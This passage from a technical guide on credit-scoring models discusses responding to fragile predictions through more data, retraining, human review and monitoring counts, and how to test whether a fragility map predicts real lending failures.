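### Acting on the results and testing the map

If a false jump occurs in a part of the input space with few training examples, the analyst should collect more data there. If there is already plenty of data, the analyst can retrain the model with a constraint, such as a penalty on roughness at the chosen lag, and then repeat the whole assessment.

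Until a better model is ready, the lender can abstain by sending an application to a person whenever one of the extra calls changes the decision. Card use alone would send about 8 per cent of applicants to a reviewer. Ordering new credit reports for just those applicants might be cheaper than a manual review.

Operators can also use the same calls for monitoring. If 1 per cent of 10,000 weekly applications are normally fragile, the weekly count will average 100 and usually vary by about 10. A count of 130 would suggest that applicants are moving into a fragile region or that the data have changed.

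Levene and Harris used artificial noise, and Xu and Sivaranjani used attacks they generated themselves. Neither test shows that a map of fragile inputs, those with high roughness, predicts failures in real use. The lender could find out by recording the roughness of every prediction when it is made and later comparing it with the outcome. If 5 per cent of stable predictions and 10 per cent of fragile ones turned out to be wrong, the difference would be more than three standard errors, given 400 fragile predictions and many more stable ones.

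The comparison should be between predictions with similar scores, because predictions near the cut-off are wrong more often. If they also tend to be fragile, roughness could appear to predict failures even if it adds no information beyond the score. The lender also learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so to test the map on applicants it would normally decline, it would have to accept a small random share of them.
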